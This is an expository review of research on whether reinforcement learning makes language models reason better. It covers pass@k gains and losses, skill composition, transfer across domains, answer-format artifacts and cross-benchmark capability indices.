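Some apparent gains in reasoning may only be gains in formatting. The base model often gave a correct answer in a form that the checking program rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. ProRL had learned the expected form from training on the same collection of puzzles. Wu and colleagues made the checker less strict before comparing the models, but they still consider formatting a possible reason for the remaining gains.

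*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings by arguing that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite order in a 300-step run. Compared with its base, the model had gained 13 olympiad problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On two other tests, it solved more problems than its base partway through training, then fewer by step 300. The run was too short to rule out a later recovery; DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, trained for far longer.

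### Skills in new combinations

Researchers can't easily know what a large model learned from its original data. They have more control in artificial tasks, where they can teach a model separate skills and then test it on combinations of those skills.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) used invented functions that transform strings of letters and found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to apply several in a row when it already knew each one. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of these functions and also found large improvements on chains of different lengths.

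*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved a model's results on chains of three to five small algebra problems when its fine-tuning examples had included chains of two. Without any such examples, there was no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that practising separate operations on data structures didn't reliably help with sequences of operations, while practising sequences helped with both.

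Training on short chains also helps with longer ones in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

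Reinforcement learning works poorly when correct combinations are too rare to sample. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained this way stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. Training first on composed examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half the training tokens of the failed attempt.

Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* Their model learned to handle more numbers than it had trained on, and to build expressions with structures it hadn't seen. It mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and remained weak at expressions with most of the operations on the right,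 such as a + (b × (c − d)).

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar limit in programming. After reinforcement learning, models could combine parts of simulation programs in ways they had almost never managed before, but their success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can help models combine skills they already have in new ways, but they offer little support for the idea that it creates those skills.

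### Gains and losses in the same model

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, found both effects in the same trained models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO for 200 steps with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each. They also trained another copy of Qwen on those problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They then sampled 1,024 answers to every question in six tests. These are the scores before and after training on mathematics alone, in per cent:

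| Test | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
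| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

There are 18 comparisons, including those for the second copy of Qwen. Pass@1 rose in 15 of them, and pass@1024 fell in 10 of those 15. Some of the changes mean little because GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so even blind guessing would produce nearly every correct answer within 1,024 attempts.

The AIME changes could also easily be chance, because they are small and each year's test has only 30 questions. On the 2024 test, Qwen after reinforcement learning failed to solve two questions that the base model had solved, one three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts. On the 2025 test, it solved two questions that the base model had not, one 24 times and the other once.

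CodeContests provides a clearer case of loss. On one problem, the base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts, while the copy of Qwen trained on mathematics and programming never did. All the trained copy's programs were too slow, whereas a correct program from the base model used an efficient method based on sorting. The trained copy also succeeded 74 times on a different problem that the base model never solved.

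The best evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new abilities is the gain on BoxNet, a puzzle in which a model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets. After training, Gemma solved 30 of 100 puzzles at least once, up from 16. Its pass@1 still fell, because it lost 2,819 correct answers on the 16 puzzles it could already solve and gained 1,011 on the 14 new ones. On one new puzzle, it went from no correct answers to 749 out of 1,024. Two answers to that puzzle, one from before training and one from after, were both in a valid format, but only the trained model's plan delivered all three boxes, so formatting doesn't explain the difference between them.

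The researchers then compared 16 answers from the base Qwen model with 16 from the mathematics-trained model on each of 240 questions, using another language model to identify the strategy behind each answer. Solving a problem by algebra and by searching through every case counted as two strategies, but using the same method in different notation counted as one. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model.

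But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster.

A strategy can be missing from 16 answers without being new to the model. One that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them. A second batch of base answers would also include some strategies missing from the first, so the share of strategies new to the model is probably well below 12.7%. The analysis also left out BoxNet, where the gains were clearest.

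### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a simplified mathematical model. Given a problem x, a language model first chooses a strategy z and then writes an answer y:

π(z, y|x) = π(z|x) × π(y|x, z)

Its chance of success is

R(x) = Σ π(z|x) × R(x, z)

where the sum covers the strategies that are valid for the problem, and R(x, z) is the chance of carrying out strategy z correctly.

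Training changes the model's preferences on the training problems x₁, x₂ and so on, and these changes carry over to a new problem x′:

π_new(z|x′) ∝ π_old(z|x′) × Π [π_new(z|xᵢ) / π_old(z|xᵢ)]^cᵢ

The product covers all the training problems, and cᵢ measures how much the model's internal representation of x′ overlaps with that of xᵢ. Suppose training makes a strategy nine times as probable on one training problem. If the overlap is 0.5, the strategy's weight on the new problem triples, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the overlap is zero, the weight stays the same.

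If training continues long enough, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support from overlapping training problems, in their original proportions to one another. Suppose a base model chooses search with probability 0.90, algebra with 0.08 and symmetry with 0.02, and training favours algebra and symmetry equally over search. Algebra's probability rises to 0.80 and symmetry's to 0.20, while search's falls to zero. If the model carries out every strategy perfectly, its success rate rises from 2% to 20% on a problem only symmetry can solve, but falls from 90% to zero on a problem only search can solve.

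The same mechanism can explain why transfer between tasks is uneven. Training on mathematics improves performance on another task if the strategies that survive training work there, and reduces it if they don't. Qwen and Gemma also tend to use different strategies at the start, so the same training problems can help one model and hurt the other.

Pass@1 and pass@1024 can also move in opposite directions. If a problem's success rate falls from 40% to 20%, the model will still almost certainly solve it within 1,024 attempts. If the rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a problem the model would almost certainly have failed to solve in 1,024 attempts becomes one it will almost certainly solve. Pass@1024 therefore depends mainly on rare successes, which contribute almost nothing to pass@1.

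This explanation relies on strong assumptions: the set of strategies is fixed, the model's internal representation of problems never changes, and the training problems don't overlap with one another (the researchers say this last condition can be relaxed somewhat). The results about pass@k also assume perfect execution. Because the set of strategies is fixed, the mathematics shows that pass@1024 can rise without the model inventing a strategy, but not that real models never invent one. The explanation also came after the results. A stronger test would measure the overlaps first and use them to predict which tasks will improve.

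### New, or very rare before?

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible next token some probability. A base model could therefore in principle write any solution, so "new" can't mean "impossible before". By that standard, even AlphaGo Zero learned nothing new, because a randomly initialised network gives every legal move some probability and could play a perfect game by chance.

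Wu and colleagues instead ask whether the success rate is above some practical threshold. When a rate might be tiny, sampling can only put an upper limit on it. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.29%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million failed attempts. Even so, Gemma's rate on the BoxNet puzzle rose from at most 0.29% to 73%, at least a 250-fold increase. For practical purposes, that is a new ability on that puzzle, even if the strategy already existed in the model.

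Researchers would get better evidence from a model whose complete training data they could search for the strategy in question. They would also need to make sure the base model knew the answer format, check the reasoning as well as the answers, and measure how well the base model performed each step separately. If the trained model succeeded far more often than better performance on those steps could explain, it would probably have learned something new.

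The answer affects how much a feedback loop can improve a model. GRPO needs at least one correct answer to learn from, so a solution that appears once in a million attempts is almost useless for training. If the loop only selects among solutions the base model already finds, it will stop improving the model once those solutions are reliable. This is one possible reason training curves level off.

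But greater reliability can also let a model solve harder problems. Suppose a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will complete an eight-step task about once in 15,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. If training on shorter tasks raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will complete the eight-step task 43% of the time, often enough for the loop to continue. The results of *Composition-RL* fit this pattern, but this process works only for tasks made up of steps that the model can already sometimes do, and *Select and Improve* suggests that a model may first need examples of how to combine them.

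Losses can accumulate in the same way, because each round of training starts from the previous round's model. If one round almost eliminates a strategy, the next will rarely sample it, even on problems that need it. Demonstrations can help prevent this. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same mathematics dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning gave a higher pass@1 (40.8%) than supervised fine-tuning (36.0%). But it reduced pass@256 from 63.2% to 55.2%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 66.9%.

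## Do gains in one domain carry over to others?

Training a language model on mathematics problems may also make it better or worse at programming, science or ordinary conversation, an effect researchers call transfer. If reinforcement learning teaches general habits, such as working step by step and checking the result, a feedback loop in one domain could improve a model in many others. If it mostly strengthens strategies that suit one domain, developers need a new supply of problems and a new verifier for each domain they care about.

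### Better reasoning or a better answer format?

A model's score can rise because it has learned how to present its answers. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in a mathematics test but writes only two-thirds of those answers in a form that the marking program can read, so it scores 40%. If training on logic puzzles teaches it to write every answer in that form, its mathematics score rises to 60%, although it has learned no mathematics.

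The prompt template can affect a model's test score far more than training in another domain does. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Knights and Knaves, which are puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Each puzzle came inside a template, a fixed text with instructions to separate the reasoning from the answer. The model scored 69.0% on the MATH500 mathematics test before training. After training, it scored 73.2% with the training template and 1.8% with Qwen's usual one.

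A score far below chance is a sign of this problem. For example, a model that scores 4% on a true-or-false test is probably giving answers that the program can't read. Several transfer studies contain scores like this.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared two ways of training a model on mathematics. They gave copies of Qwen3-14B-Base the same 47,000 problems. One copy learned through GRPO, with correct answers as the reward. Another learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, including its long reasoning. Both improved greatly at mathematics, but only the first improved consistently elsewhere. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

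| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
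| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The researchers summarised transfer with a transferability index. They first averaged the relative gains for each group of tests:

ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / (score before)

They then divided a group's average by the average for mathematics:

transferability index = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means the other group's scores rose half as much as the mathematics scores, in relative terms. On four tests that need little reasoning, including CoQA and IFEval, the index was +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for imitation.

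The index can mislead because it involves two divisions, and dividing by a small number inflates the result. ACPBench scores rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after reinforcement learning. That is a relative gain of 511%, which makes up 87% of the total relative gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests. For that group, Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation, but calculating it from their published scores gives about 84 and 86. Without ACPBench, the figures would be about 15 and 0.

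Another copy learned from solutions without the long reasoning. On the tests that need little reasoning, its scores had an average relative fall of 45%, compared with 65% for the first imitating copy. But its index was −250, because the formula divides by the gain in mathematics, which was very small. The individual scores are a better guide, and they give fairly strong evidence for reinforcement learning, which did better than imitation of the long reasoning on 11 of the study's 12 tests.

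Imitation also changed the model more than reinforcement learning did. When asked to write a resignation email, the copy trained by imitation used 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, including many instances of "wait" and "hmm", compared with 14 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to what it already does because the model learns from its own successful attempts, while copying another model's solutions also teaches it that model's style.

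Part of the damage may therefore be to the format of the model's answers. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text is factual, and a score of 2.3% is far below what guessing would achieve. The imitating copy was probably writing out its reasoning instead of giving the short answer the test required. That is still a failure for users, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the underlying knowledge. Imitation training also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) 50 times higher, which could account for some of the extra change.

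They also surveyed publicly available models and found a similar pattern. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by imitation had a negative index, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. But seven of the nine had started from models already trained to follow instructions, and the six trained by reinforcement learning had all started from base models. A model that already follows instructions well has more of that ability to lose, so the controlled comparison is better evidence than the survey.

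### Gains inside and outside the training domain

Reinforcement learning can outperform imitation without helping in every domain. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 tests covering mathematics, programming and knowledge-based subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

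The average gain depends on two models, both trained with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model writes its own programming problems. Before that training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 0.5% of the short programming problems in the MBPP test, while a model from the same family less than half its size solved 67.3%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 4.3% on TabFact, a true-or-false test. Neither score is a believable measure of the model's ability. After training, these scores rose to 76.8% and 64.7%. Without these two models, the average change would be −0.2 points inside the training domain and −3.7 points outside it.

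Format problems can also look like lost ability. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, which had been trained on mathematics and programming, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, a test of judging facts. Much of that drop was probably due to the format of its answers rather than worse judgment.

Hu and colleagues weighted tests by their number of problems, so larger tests affect the averages more. The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model improved on six of the nine tests outside programming, but its average across the nine fell by 23 points, mainly because its score on LegalBench, a large collection of legal questions, dropped from 61.7% to 17.5%.

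The researchers got clearer evidence by training separate copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Each copy trained on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, programming or knowledge-based reasoning. None improved significantly overall outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere.

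That loss was uneven. The mathematics copy improved on eight of the twelve other tests, including most of the programming ones. Only two of its scores fell by more than half a point. FinBench, a test of financial questions, fell from 52.0% to 44.7%, and MedQA, a medical test, fell from 26.1% to 23.3%. FinBench scores fell in all three copies, so the cause of that drop was probably not specific to mathematics.

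Hu and colleagues started from different models than Huan and colleagues did, which helps explain why their results appear to conflict. Huan's team trained a base model that had never learned to follow instructions, so almost any reinforcement learning could make its answers more usable. Hu's team mostly chose models that could already follow instructions and reason at length, so these had less to gain from learning to format their answers. Even among these models, the choice of model still matters. When Hu's team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other domains.

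### Which domains help each other?

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, programming and puzzles separately, then tested each version on all three. These are its average scores, in per cent:

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Programming | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |

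Mathematics training more than doubled the puzzle average, but much of the rise came from one test, ZebraLogic, on which the base model scored 0.3%. Programming training raised that score to 31.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version already trained to follow instructions, scored 31.5% without any of this training, so the base model may mostly have been learning to answer in the required form.

Results for the instruction-following version are therefore more informative. Mathematics training raised its score on Knights and Knaves logic puzzles from 10.1% to 26.9%, but lowered its score on ZebraLogic, another kind of logic puzzle, from 31.5% to 24.6% and its programming average from 72.9% to 67.4%. Training on Knights and Knaves raised its score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, from 69.0% to 73.2%.

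The choice of problems within a domain can matter as much as the domain. The mathematics problems came from two collections, one of competition problems and one of Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Training on Countdown alone lowered the base model's average programming score from 67.5% to 29.6%. Training on competition problems alone raised its score on one programming test from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered its score on the other from 64.8% to 39.2%. Averaging the two scores can hide such large changes because they are in opposite directions.

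Mathematics training raised programming scores in the experiment by Huan and colleagues and on most tests in the single-domain runs by Hu and colleagues. The loss that Li's team found is therefore not a general rule.

Hu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the kinds of reasoning that each domain needs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 problems and used another model to label each step, for example as planning, calculating or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in two domains using the Jeffreys divergence:

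J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains. J is 0 when the two mixes are identical. If one domain is half planning and half calculating, and the other is 25% planning and 75% calculating, J is about 0.27. The measured values of J were 0.18 for mathematics and programming, 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge-based problems, and 0.69 for programming and knowledge-based problems.

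This fits the finding that mathematics and programming help each other more than they help with medicine or law. But J is the same in both directions and transfer often isn't, so similarity between domains can't be the whole explanation. In Hu's experiment, training on knowledge-based problems significantly improved mathematics, while training on mathematics made the average for knowledge-based tests worse.

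### Why almost any training raises mathematics scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a particularly uneven pattern. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The logic problems were Knights and Knaves, and the puzzles were of 36 other types. The table gives the scores at the beginning and end of training, in per cent:

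| Training | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Every kind of training raised the MATH500 score by 18 to 26 points, and training on logic puzzles raised it nearly as much as training on mathematics problems. Training on other subjects hardly improved the logic score. The model solved 97.7% of the logic problems after training on them, but never more than 32.9% after training on anything else. If the training had taught a general ability to reason, the logic and puzzle scores should have risen much more.

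Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 had already seen a lot of mathematics before the experiment, and that reinforcement learning made this knowledge easier to use. Logic puzzles were probably much rarer in its original data, so training in other domains had less knowledge of them to bring out. The researchers didn't test this directly, which would require comparing models whose original data contained different amounts of mathematics.

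Answer format is another likely cause. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the same base model solved 71.6% of MATH500 without further training, which is higher than any final MATH500 score in the table. On the science test, Yin's team measured 43.4%, whereas Yang's starting scores were 8–11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The base model could evidently solve many problems for which Yang's team gave it no credit.

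The true gain in mathematics is hard to work out from these figures because the scores recorded during training seem to have been too low for the trained models as well. In a later evaluation, Yang's team measured 82.8% for the mathematics-trained model, rather than the 66.3% recorded during training. Some real improvement is therefore likely. But when a model is already strong in mathematics, a large rise in its mathematics score after training on another subject is weak evidence of better general reasoning. A rise on a task where the base model is weak but gives readable answers would be stronger evidence.

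### Separating the problems from the reward

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually differs from reinforcement learning on conversation in both the problems and the reward. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts of one type: competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects (mostly science and technology), or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model, trained on human preferences, that scored the whole response without access to the correct answer.

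| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
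| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Neither the prompts nor the reward made much difference to mathematics scores. Chat training raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points and mathematics training raised it by 8.2. Mathematics training had a slightly larger advantage on the hardest problems, leading to a score of 14.3% across three years of AIME, compared with 11.7% for chat training.

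Format explains little of this gain. The researchers examined the wrong answers on MATH500 and found that only 1.8% of the base model's answers had correct reasoning in an unreadable format. Mathematics training cut these format errors by 1.2 points and reasoning errors by 7. The measured gain was also much smaller than the 18 to 26 points Yang's team found, as expected if the base model had been scored properly from the start.

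Yin and colleagues suggest that chat training can improve mathematics because a good reward model has learned to recognise correct reasoning and can reward it without an answer key. In that case, the reward model supplies information from outside the loop, as CUA-Master's annotator did for computer tasks. Another possibility, compatible with the first, is that Qwen3 needed only a little training to use abilities it already had. This is plausible because most of the gains in mathematics and programming were in place after training on 1,000 prompts.

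Conversational performance depended much more on the training. Mathematics training with an answer check raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5% to 64.2%, which is 71% of the gain from chat training with a reward model. The corresponding share on AlpacaEval 2 was only 45%. Training on more checkable problems didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the model trained on mathematics.

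Checking only whether a final answer is correct doesn't reward a model for explaining clearly or getting the tone of a letter right. But a reward model may also favor the same things as the language models that judge the chat tests, including long and heavily formatted responses. After the Arena-Hard scores were adjusted for length and formatting, chat training still led by 77.0% to 62.8%. Length and formatting therefore explain little of the difference, although the adjustment can't remove every preference that the judge and the reward model share.

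### Training on artificial tasks

Artificial tasks offer an unlimited supply of new problems with exact answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of over 100 programs that generate such problems and check the answers. The tasks include algebra, logic, geometry, games and questions about networks. Developers can adjust the difficulty, for example by adding points to a network or using longer words in a spelling task.

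The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of tasks at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks, which require following or designing a procedure, raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score to 45.6%, and training on logic raised its pattern-recognition score from 11.6% to 24.9%. But its scores on visual puzzles known as ARC fell by about 2 points after training on either algebra or games.

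These results have the same weakness as other studies' results. All the tasks come from one library, and the reward included a bonus for using the expected answer format. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that learning the format explains part of the sharp early rise in reward. The test scores counted only correct answers, but learning the format could raise them too, because a program can't mark an answer correct if it can't find it.

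Tests from outside the library reduce this problem. The researchers trained two models on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, then gave them standard mathematics tests:

| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.5% | 58.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45.1% | 46.2% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

Only Qwen's gain on MATH is much larger than chance would produce. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so Llama's gain of 1.1 points could easily be chance, and the GSM8K gains are smaller than their standard errors of about 1.2 points. Llama also trained for longer than Qwen, 800 steps compared with 600. Training on artificial problems can therefore improve performance on human-written ones, but the effect depends heavily on the model.

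The paper also claims that training can produce entirely new abilities, based on a rise in Qwen's score on an unfamiliar game from zero to 3.3% after training on other games. Each run used 50 test problems, so the gain is fewer than two correct answers per run, which is much too small to support the claim.

### Covering more domains in training

Developers who want a broadly capable model don't have to rely on transfer. They can train on several domains together. Yang and colleagues compared this with training one specialist per domain and with training on the domains one after another:

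| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three separate specialists | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| All three domains mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |

One model trained on a mixture of all three domains nearly matched the mathematics specialist and beat the other two specialists. GRPO was already general in that it could produce a specialist in each domain. The single model was good at all three because it was trained on each of them, rather than because its gains transferred to new domains.

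Training on the domains in sequence was much less reliable. Training on science and then mathematics gave scores of 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science, while the reverse order gave 83.3% and 40.8%. The team doesn't know why the order matters so much. Later training may overwrite strategies that the earlier domain needed, whereas training on a mixture keeps rewarding all of them.

Training on several domains together can still lower performance in some of them. When Li and colleagues combined mathematics, programming and puzzles, the average over all their tests rose to 56.6%, the best result of any combination. But the puzzle average was 49.7%, compared with 62.0% for training on puzzles alone. When they trained on mathematics and puzzles without programming, the programming average fell to 44.9%, from the base model's 67.5%. Including some problems from a domain can therefore prevent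 other training from lowering performance in it.

### Small models, mostly from one family

The models trained in these controlled experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the evidence is mixed on whether gains carry over better in larger models. In the survey by Huan and colleagues, 32-billion-parameter models trained by imitation lost less performance outside mathematics than 7-billion-parameter ones. But Hu and colleagues found no clear benefit from size after reinforcement learning. One mathematics-trained model with 7 billion parameters gained 8.4 points outside its domain, while its 32-billion-parameter counterpart showed no change. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the models also differed in other ways.

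A more serious limitation is that all of these teams drew their main conclusions from training Qwen models, including the small DeepSeek model, which is itself built on Qwen. Several studies add a Llama model as a check, and its results sometimes differ. Artificial tasks that raised Qwen's score on MATH by nearly 10 points gave Llama almost no gain, yet in Hu's experiment Llama improved outside mathematics while the Qwen-based model got worse. The Berkeley team similarly found that training on the same mathematics problems could raise Qwen's score and lower Gemma's on the same test. When training in one domain helps in another, the gain may therefore depend as much on what Qwen learned before the experiment as on the two domains.

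## Have the leading AI systems improved across the board?

The models people use are much larger than those in the transfer experiments, and companies train them on many more kinds of problems. The leading commercial models have improved at mathematics, programming and science questions at the same time. They still fail at most of the freelance projects that researchers have given them.

### One factor behind many tests

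A model that does well on one benchmark (a standard test) usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people's test scores in 1904, and proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, lay behind it. Researchers now look for such factors with principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, that sum accounts for

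share of variation = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five tests, the share is 20% if r = 0, 60% if r = 0.5 and 90% if r = 0.875.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a share of 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The usual figure for people is 40–60%. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of benchmarks, found a share of only about half.

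A large common factor can come from the passage of time as well as from one general ability, so it doesn't show that models have such an ability. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and average 20 points on each of two tests, and half are new and average 80. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 and are unrelated to scores on the other. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the two tests is still 0.97. Krakauer adds that models learn from much of the same internet text, and that developers try to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks.

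He also analysed models from different periods separately. The common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. Such training may have improved some skills more than others. But four models are far too few to establish this, since the largest factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if their scores were random. Several benchmarks were also nearly saturated by then, and differences between models that all score close to 100% are mostly noise.

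Researchers don't agree on the number of factors either. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the single factor in Ilić's work with the three found in a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

### A single scale for capability

Epoch AI uses the common factor to build its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. The index allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests, provided that other models link those tests. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

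expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's index value, D is the index value at which a model would score 50%, and s is the steepness of the curve. If D = 150 and s = 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12% and a model at 160 about 88%. If s = 0.4, the same rise takes 10 index points instead of 20.

The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The highest score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, the rise from 12% to 88% would take about 17 months on the first curve and less than nine months on the second. A benchmark can therefore go from hard to nearly solved within a year while general progress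 stays steady.

Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a score of 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is close to the trend Epoch AI fitted to earlier models, which predicted about 165, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171.

Reinforcement learning is one possible cause of the faster progress. Epoch AI observes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, but other things changed at the same time. Comparing two DeepSeek models is more informative because both started from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the index, and DeepSeek-R1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scores 139.7. That 6.6-point gain is more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. But R1 also had extra fine-tuning on examples, and many of the index's benchmarks test mathematics and programming, which were central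 to R1's training.

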